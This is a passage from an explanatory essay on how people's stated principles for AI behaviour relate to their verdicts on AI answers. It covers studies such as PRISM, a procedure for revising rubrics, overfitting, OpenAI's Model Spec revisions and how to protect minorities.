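| Use a better statistical model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Extra information can make predictions worse because the model must estimate many more numbers, and some of those estimates fit only chance patterns in the training data. Even the best personal information would correct 13 pairs in 10,000. The link between priorities and reputations can be real and still have no effect here, because a difference of about one point rarely changes which answer wins when scores in a conversation typically span 52 points.

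People's own earlier ratings predicted their preferences hardly any better than their stated principles did, so the table doesn't show that stated principles are useless. Chen and colleagues found signs that people differ stably in how much they reward length and several other features. But each person had only about six conversations, too few to measure those differences for a particular person. Rewards estimated from two halves of a participant's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. The prediction test therefore can't show that choices reveal more about a person than principles do.

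### The same principle in different people's words

A priority may predict so little partly because people use the same word for different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, June 2026) analysed the descriptions of a well-behaved AI that PRISM's participants had written before their conversations. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, followed by friendliness and care at 23 per cent, politeness at 22 and protection from harm at 21.

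Most people who asked for truth just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more had different ideas of how to find it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, and others wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. All of them could set the factuality slider to 100, but on a disputed medical question, an answer that gives only the expert consensus would satisfy those who wanted consensus and might seem one-sided to those who wanted all sides.

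People openly disagreed about other principles. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Of those who mentioned guardrails, the restrictions on what an AI will say or do, 65 per cent supported them and 23 per cent objected. Hardly anyone used the word "autonomy", but 18 per cent of all participants opposed an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, and some of them wrote that it should leave decisions to people. Many also attached conditions, such as "unless otherwise asked", which a slider can't record.

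These percentages cover only what participants thought to mention. A participant who didn't mention safety may have taken it for granted, and the survey averages suggest that many did. Sorting the comments also required judgment, and two human coders reached an agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of those answers contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the answer with the most errors. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate how someone who sincerely values truth can choose an inaccurate answer because she doesn't know the facts. Such a choice is poor evidence against her principle.

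### Whether flaws in the data explain the weak link

Participants rated nearly everything in the survey as important, which left little room for their priorities to differ. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing each person's scores with her own average, but this adjustment can exaggerate small differences. Someone whose scores all lie between 90 and 94 can appear to have priorities as pronounced as those of someone whose scores run from 20 to 100. Clustered high scores can't explain the whole result, because scores for safety and for reflecting the participant's own values were widely spread, and the extra rewards for their text measures were still only 0.20 and 0.02, neither distinguishable from zero. Using unadjusted scores or ranks also gave much the same average.

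A priority can't affect someone's ratings if the answers hardly differ in the quality she cares about. For example, a participant who values safety can't use it to choose between four equally safe answers to a question about recipes. The favourite answers scored 85 out of 100 for safety on average, and in about a fifth of the conversations on open subjects, participants said that their own values were not relevant to their choice. If this were the main problem, priorities should matter more in conversations about controversial subjects, where safety presumably varies more. The extra reward for cautious phrases was 0.19 points both in those conversations and in the others, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule the explanation out.

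The text measures are a more serious weakness. Software that only counts numbers and capital letters can rate an answer full of wrong dates as factual. Chen and colleagues compared each measure with participants' own ratings of the same quality and found almost no relation for factuality, helpfulness or safety. Only the measures for good writing and several viewpoints were clearly related to participants' ratings, and those relations were weak. The near-zero average of 0.09 therefore mostly reflects crude measurement. A capable language model that grades answers against a rubric could judge factuality much better than a word count does, and the link with stated priorities might then be stronger. The results for model reputations also suggest this, but a reputation averages out the noise in single ratings, so better measurement may not be the only reason reputations did well.

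The models are also out of date. Kirk and colleagues had told them to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, and 12.9 per cent of the answers that Chen and colleagues analysed stop mid-sentence because of a limit on output. People's preference for longer answers may partly be a preference for finished sentences or enough detail to be useful, though the analysis held truncation constant. Answers from today's models rarely have these flaws, so people comparing them may pay more attention to other qualities. Leaving out any one of the 21 models barely changed the average link with priorities, but all of them are old, so this check doesn't show whether the link would be similar for newer models.

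*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this question. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants returned to talk to newer models without knowing which was which. They preferred models trained on the PRISM ratings to a generic one, so their tastes still bore some relation to the ratings of the 2023 answers. Training on a person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's. Other models received a written profile of the participant, based either on what the person had said they wanted from an AI and their past conversations, or only on facts such as age and employment. The difference between the two kinds of profile was minimal. The newer models were small or medium-sized and released in 2024, though, and a current model might make better use of a person's stated principles.

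### What a study designed for this question would need

A better study would construct pairs of answers that differ in only one quality. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* to study which emails people want an AI to draft. Their 16 descriptions of emails combined high or low urgency, high or low effort, two levels of importance to the sender, and routine or new business. In 750 comparisons by 50 people, effort predicted the choices and urgency did not, although participants ranked urgency as the most important factor. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong because the average ranks were close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. But the study could separate the effects of the two factors because they varied independently. In a study of AI answers, raters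 who know neither the participants' principles nor their choices should check that the answers differ in the intended quality, and experts should check the facts.

Participants would also have to judge many more answers. Even if people differ as much as Chen and colleagues' statistical model implies, an estimate of how strongly one person favors longer answers would have a reliability of only about 0.04 when based on three conversations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 260 conversations per person, 87 times as many. A study could use far fewer if it paired answers designed to differ sharply in length, because each choice would reveal more about the person's preference for length.

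*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) fairly compared how well written principles and past choices predict people's preferences between gambles. Its 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that might choose for them in similar lotteries with real money at stake. Given a participant's past choices, the AI predicted 74 per cent of their new ones, compared with 71 per cent from their written instructions. Two past choices were as useful as the instructions. But when an AI wrote the instructions, they predicted about as well as the full set of choices. Written principles can evidently contain the information needed to predict choices, but people have difficulty putting it into words. It is unknown whether this holds for moral principles.

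A study of values could copy this structure with answers from current models. Participants would state principles at several levels of detail, from "be helpful" to "mention the notice period when someone resigns", since CoVal's criteria for single prompts helped predict choices. For each pair of answers, they would say which one their principle favours, which one they like better and which one an AI should give. PRISM's scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" doesn't separate liking an answer from thinking an AI should give it. The researchers would vary whether the principles or the answers came first, and test whether each person's principles predict their choices on new prompts, including emergencies, better than a prediction that treats everyone alike.

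## What to do with a rubric when principles and verdicts diverge

Even a well-designed study will leave a developer with cases in which people reject the answer that their own principle favours. The evidence on noise, wording and unstated exceptions suggests that any list of these mismatches will include both faults in the rubric and lapses by the participants. Different kinds of mismatch need different repairs, so the developer should sort them before changing anything.

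### A procedure in six steps

1. Ask the same participants about the same cases again, a week or two later. If the majority changes, give the first verdict less weight and leave the principle and the rubric alone.
2. Show independent readers the principle and both answers, without the rubric's scores. If they think the principle favours a different answer from the one the rubric scores higher, redraft the rubric item.
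3. Ask participants whether their principle has an exception for such cases or whether something else outweighs it. An exception belongs in the wording of the principle, and then in the item. A competing consideration needs an item of its own, and the principle stays as it is.
4. Show some participants the case without a detail that should make no difference. If the majority changes, set aside the verdict on the original version and use the verdict on the plain one.
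5. Compare each participant's verdict with her own principle, to find out how many people contradict themselves and how many just disagree with one another. People who contradict themselves may want to revise the principle or the verdict. Disagreement between people shows neither to be wrong.
6. Take what remains back to the participants, with the arguments on both sides and a proposed wording. Change the rubric if they approve the wording, and otherwise record the case as unresolved.

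Checking whether people still hold a verdict before looking for exceptions to the principle saves work. Otherwise, a developer may write an exception to explain a verdict that people would have reversed two weeks later.

The developer has to repeat all the cases in the first step, including those where the rubric already matches the majority. When people are almost evenly divided, chance decides which side has the majority on a given day, so a second try will turn some mismatches into matches and some matches into mismatches. If the developer rechecks only the mismatches, she will find only the changes that help the rubric.

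Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar way of sorting preference data. They would discard or discount ratings from people who have no opinion, redesign questions when people make up an opinion on the spot, repair the task when raters misunderstand it, and train on the rest. When they sorted the 44 inconsistent pairs of identical items from PRISM, they attributed 25 to raters having no opinion, 14 to opinions made up on the spot, 4 to misunderstandings of the task, and only one to a genuine opinion that was still taking shape.

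The line between the first two groups is doubtful because Ghafouri and colleagues based it on each item's topic. They assume that a greeting gives nobody a reason for an opinion, so all the inconsistent ratings of greetings ended up in the first group. A developer should specify in advance which test result leads to which diagnosis, and have two people sort the mismatches independently.

Repetition also can't detect a consistent misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her ratings will be consistent, but they won't measure what the developer intended. To catch this, the developer can ask participants which answer they think the principle favours, as well as which they prefer.

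### Sorting Rubric A's mismatches

The invented Rubric A, which contains autonomy without exceptions, disagreed with the majority in 18 of 40 cases. Somebody's life was at risk in 12 of the 18. Suppose the procedure sorts them like this, and that the 22 original matches all survive repetition:

| Diagnosis | Cases without risk to life | Cases with risk to life | What changes | Matches so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
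| Before sorting | – | – | – | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Mismatch vanishes on repetition | 2 | 3 | Weight of the first verdict | 27 (67.5%) |
| Fault of translation | 4 | 0 | Rubric item | 31 (77.5%) |
| Missing exception | 0 | 6 | Principle, then rubric item | 37 (92.5%) |
| Irrelevant detail | 0 | 2 | Weight of the original verdict | 39 (97.5%) |
| Lasting split | 0 | 1 | Nothing yet | 39 (97.5%) |

The four translation faults come from the badly drafted item about unrequested advice. The two irrelevant details are a name and a portrait. When the case includes the portrait of a climber called Anna, most people want the chatbot to argue with her, but without the portrait, most want it to answer her question.

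The six missing exceptions all involve users who, like the man with chest pains, don't seem to realise that they are in danger. Once the developer has removed the influence of noise and irrelevant details, an exception only for users who may not realise that a life is at risk matches the majority in 14 of these 15 cases. Rubric B's exception for any risk to life matches 7, and Rubric A without any exception matches 8. Rubric B originally matched 12 and Rubric A only 3, but five of Rubric B's matches depended on noise or on an irrelevant detail.

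Of the 17 repaired mismatches, better measurement fixed seven and redrafting fixed ten. The original Rubric A would have matched 29 of the 40 cases (72.5 per cent) if the developer had measured the verdicts properly at the start. If she announced that her revision had raised the rubric's accuracy from 55 to 97.5 per cent, she would wrongly credit the revision with 17.5 points that came from the second round of questions and the plainer descriptions.

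The developer should also measure the endorsement rate again, because the 88 people who endorsed unqualified autonomy did not vote for the new exception, and the 61 who endorsed Rubric B's principle voted for a broader one. If 79 of the 100 endorse the narrow version, the revision has lowered endorsement by nine percentage points, and the developer should report that.

### Testing the revised rubric on new cases

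The developer wrote the exception after seeing the verdicts it had to explain, so the 97.5 per cent figure does not predict how well the rubric will do on new cases. She could have matched the same six cases with six separate exceptions, one for chest pains, one for a gas leak and so on, and learned nothing about a seventh case. This is overfitting, in which a rule fits the peculiarities of the cases used to write it and does worse on others.

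She therefore needs new cases, with the same mixture of subjects, and participants who took no part in the revision. She should measure their verdicts as carefully as the first set, or the rubric will seem to get worse merely because the new data are noisier. Suppose that she collects 120 such cases:

| | First 40 cases, verdicts remeasured | 120 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Rubric A | 29 (72.5%) | 86 (72%) |
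| Revised rubric | 39 (97.5%) | 100 (83%) |

The original rubric does about as well on the new cases as on the first set, since nobody had fitted it to that set. The revised rubric scores 14 points lower than before but still does better than the original. The two rank different answers higher in 22 of the new cases, and the majority agrees with the revised rubric in 18 of those. If the two were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries. The developer should report the revised rubric's score on the new cases, which is 83 per cent.

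If she then studies the 20 new misses and revises the rubric again, she will have fitted it partly to the 120 cases and will need a fresh set to test it. CoVal's follow-up study used new answers to old prompts, which is an easier test than this one.

### How OpenAI compared people's rankings with its Model Spec

OpenAI's August 2025 collective alignment study is the best-known attempt to revise a developer's written principles in response to verdicts. About 1,000 participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their rankings, but they did not review the Model Spec.

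OpenAI had a reasoning model read the Model Spec and rank the same four answers by how well they fit it. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

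The 80 per cent agreement may overstate how well the Model Spec fits people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the Model Spec. The model could agree with people because it has learned what they tend to like, whatever the Model Spec contains. GPT-4o similarly agreed with people without a constitution in Findeis and colleagues' experiment. Having the model rank the answers again without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to the document.

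OpenAI looked for amendments in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. This carries the same risk of overfitting as the revision of Rubric A, because it selects changes for their fit to a set of rankings. In the second, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed, but no researcher could read all the answers from a much larger group.

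### Which disagreements changed the Model Spec

OpenAI called a proposal a clarification if the behaviour people wanted already fitted the document's principles and only the wording was unclear, and a change of principle otherwise. This is roughly the difference between the second and third steps of the procedure above. The company was less willing to change rules that rank high in the document's order of authority.

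The main published example of an adopted change is a clarification about political content. The April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which came out before the study, already allowed general persuasive political content, including criticism of a particular politician, as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or a group. The October edition (2025) allows persuasive content for a broad audience under the same condition, whatever its political topic or subject. Both editions present a speech in favour of "Candidate X" as an acceptable answer, so the amendment made the rule easier to read without changing much of what it permits.

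The October edition has two other additions on subjects that came up in the study. One is an example in which the chatbot writes a paragraph criticising conversion therapy for gay and trans people, and a refusal is a violation. The other is guidance on indirect signs of suicidal intent, illustrated by a user who has lost his job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The study may not be the only reason for this guidance, because OpenAI also added advice on delusions and mania to the same section.

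OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable support. Two summaries of the company's decisions, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report that many participants wanted the chatbot to write more political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. A large share also wanted the chatbot to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it hoped to allow this, but postponed it for further research and product work.

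An example in the Model Spec helps explain the refusal on political content. A 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the chatbot to change his mind. Under the rule, the chatbot may give him general arguments for the other candidate but may not build a case around his circumstances. Without this limit, anyone could pretend to be the voter they wanted to manipulate and collect the arguments. Many people would probably see no harm in a tailored answer here, though, since he asked for it.

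A verdict on the father's conversation alone leaves this out, because the harm comes from other people's use of the same rule. That is a good reason to keep a rule even when it conflicts with popular verdicts on single cases. But the participants never had the chance to weigh it. OpenAI acknowledges that they judged each behaviour in isolation, for example erotica without considering children's safety, and that it didn't take its final proposals back to them. It could have done so, since in pilot studies reported in February 2025 it had around 1,000 people review proposed rules as well as the model's behaviour.

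Postponement is harder to assess than refusal. In the October edition, OpenAI's own instructions can override the ban on erotica but users' and developers' instructions can't, so the company could lift it for adults alone. But in September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that after repeated delays the "adult mode" had no launch date and the restrictions still applied. For a user, a postponement without a date is much like a refusal. A developer who accepts a verdict but can't yet act on it should publish the condition she is waiting for, so that others can tell when she has met it.

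### Who decides the remaining cases

One of Rubric A's mismatches remains. It concerns a Jehovah's Witness who is about to have an operation and asks a chatbot to help her write an instruction refusing blood transfusions, knowing that the refusal could kill her. In both rounds, 52 of the 100 participants want the chatbot to try to change her mind first, and 48 want it simply to help.

The fifth step shows what kind of split this is. Twelve of the 52 never endorsed the autonomy principle, and suppose another 9 think it allows the chatbot to argue. The other 31 accept that they are going against their own principle. The developer can show them the conflict and let them revise either the principle or the verdict, as reflective equilibrium recommends. If they still want to keep both, she has learned that they think other considerations can outweigh autonomy. More reflection is unlikely to bring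 the two sides together, so somebody has to choose.

At OpenAI, staff make that choice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and people from several departments approve the final text. Staff know things that participants don't, such as how reliably a model can infer a user's intent, but they also have their own interests. One of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, which could easily influence a decision about erotica or politics. Publishing the reason for each rejected proposal lets outsiders judge which concern led to the rejection.

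Participants could make more of these decisions themselves. *What are human values* (2024) describes a trial in which 500 Americans considered three deliberately divisive prompts, such as a request for advice about abortion, and voted on which values were wisest. Afterwards, 89 per cent thought the result was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although these people had no extra votes. People may accept losing a decision if they respect how the group made it. But calling a result fair is still an endorsement, and some people whose values lost might change their minds once a chatbot applied the result to them.

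Many lasting disagreements don't need a single answer for everybody. OpenAI separates hard rules, which users can't change, from defaults, which they can. If people disagree about whether a chatbot should add safety advice to a recipe, the developer can choose either behavior as the default and let users switch. This works when the user bears the consequences, but not when the risk falls on somebody else, because the user would then be choosing on that person's behalf.

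The patient has already said what she wants, so a default can't help her, but the same reasoning suggests a rule for close splits. Someone who wants to read an argument about transfusions can ask for one, but someone who doesn't can't undo having read it. When people are almost evenly divided and the risk falls only on an adult who understands it, the chatbot should do what she asks. This rule favors autonomy, which the developer can defend by pointing out that most participants endorsed autonomy, with or without an exception for people unaware of the danger.

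### When a principle should hold against the majority

If the split over transfusions had been 80 to 20, the majority would have a stronger claim, but few of them would ever be in the patient's position. If one person in a hundred shares her faith, a random panel of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody who does.

Voting on principles does not guarantee that minorities are protected either. Caputo objects that Collective Constitutional AI chose its principles by majority vote even though substantial minorities disagreed. This is a little unfair to Huang and colleagues, who designed their formula to protect the smaller of two voting groups. But the formula does not protect people too few to form one of those groups. If a statement offends 3 per cent of each group and everyone else accepts it, it scores 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94, far above the cut-off of 0.723.

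A principle should hold against popular verdicts when those verdicts would deny a minority something most people expect for themselves. The developer can test for this by changing only who is asking. Half of a new group of participants could read about the Jehovah's Witness, and the other half about a patient who refuses blood because he is afraid of infection. If most people would help him without argument but would argue with her, their verdict depends on her religion, and the developer should treat it like the verdict that depended on Anna's portrait. If they would argue with both patients, they have a general view about medical risk, and the developer has less reason to overrule them.

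Some protections should be hard rules, because they would do little good if a majority could suspend them case by case. In Tallahassee, 42 per cent of voters opposed letting a Black citizen run for mayor. Had they been a majority, a developer who followed majority verdicts would have had to build their opinion into a rubric. The Model Spec has a hard rule against such discrimination, which users cannot override. A chatbot may write an advertisement for a flatmate that excludes parents, but it must leave out a line excluding white people.

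A developer could abuse such rules by claiming that a minority is threatened whenever a verdict is inconvenient. She should therefore list the protected principles before she collects any verdicts. She should also ask participants whether each principle should hold even when most people dislike the result, not just whether they agree with it. A participant who says yes has authorised her to overrule later verdicts that conflict with the principle, including his own.

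### Why a rubric needs two scores

Combining endorsement and accuracy in one score would make rubrics easier to compare, but the choice of weights would often decide which one wins. Before the sorting, Rubric A had 88 per cent endorsement and 55 per cent accuracy, and Rubric B had 61 and 77.5. If w is the weight on accuracy, then

combined score = (1 − w) × endorsement rate + w × pairwise accuracy

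With equal weights, Rubric A scores higher, by 71.5 to 69.25. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy, Rubric B scores higher, by 70.9 to 68.2. The two tie at a weight of about 0.55, and no experiment can establish that 0.5 is right and 0.6 wrong, because choosing the weight means taking a view about which judgments should count. Accuracy and endorsement also aren't measured on the same scale. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, but an endorsement rate of 50 per cent means that half the participants did not agree with the principle.

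Reporting endorsement and accuracy separately also helps the developer decide what to do next. If people endorse the rubric but its accuracy is low, the developer has reason to look for bad drafting or missing exceptions. High accuracy with low endorsement suggests that the rubric has picked up something people would disown, such as a preference for long answers. An average of 70 per cent could come from either pattern. For the revised Rubric A, the developer would report 79 per cent endorsement, 83 per cent accuracy on new cases, and one of the first 40 cases unresolved.

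Training needs a single target, so a developer can't train a model to pursue two rubrics that favour opposite answers. The developer can still assess a rubric on both endorsement and accuracy, because these measures apply to the rubric rather than to individual answers. The developer can then choose a version and train the model on the single reward it produces.

The objection is right that she can't postpone the choice forever. If she leaves the transfusion case out of the rubric, the trained model will still respond to such patients in some way, and the items on helpfulness or safety will determine how. It is better to choose and label the choice as provisional. She can do this without a combined score by setting a minimum for each measure in advance, for example 60 per cent endorsement and 75 per cent accuracy on new cases. She can then choose the passing version that best predicts verdicts.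 Setting those minimums also involves value judgments, but anyone can see and dispute them.

The rubric may also change during training. The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) repeatedly compares answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model, has a language model extract new criteria from the differences, and adds them to the reward. This can correct faults that nobody foresaw when drafting the rubric. But no participant has voted on the added criteria, so the original endorsement rate no longer describes the whole rubric. The developer has to measure both endorsement and agreement with case verdicts again.

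A developer who trains on preferences without a written rubric can still check what she is rewarding. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) convert a reward model, which learns from many human preferences how to score answers, into a rubric that people can read. They warn that reward models can pick up quirks of the labelling process and unintended biases. Once these are written down, participants can vote on them like any other principle, and the developer can remove those they reject before she trains the next model.
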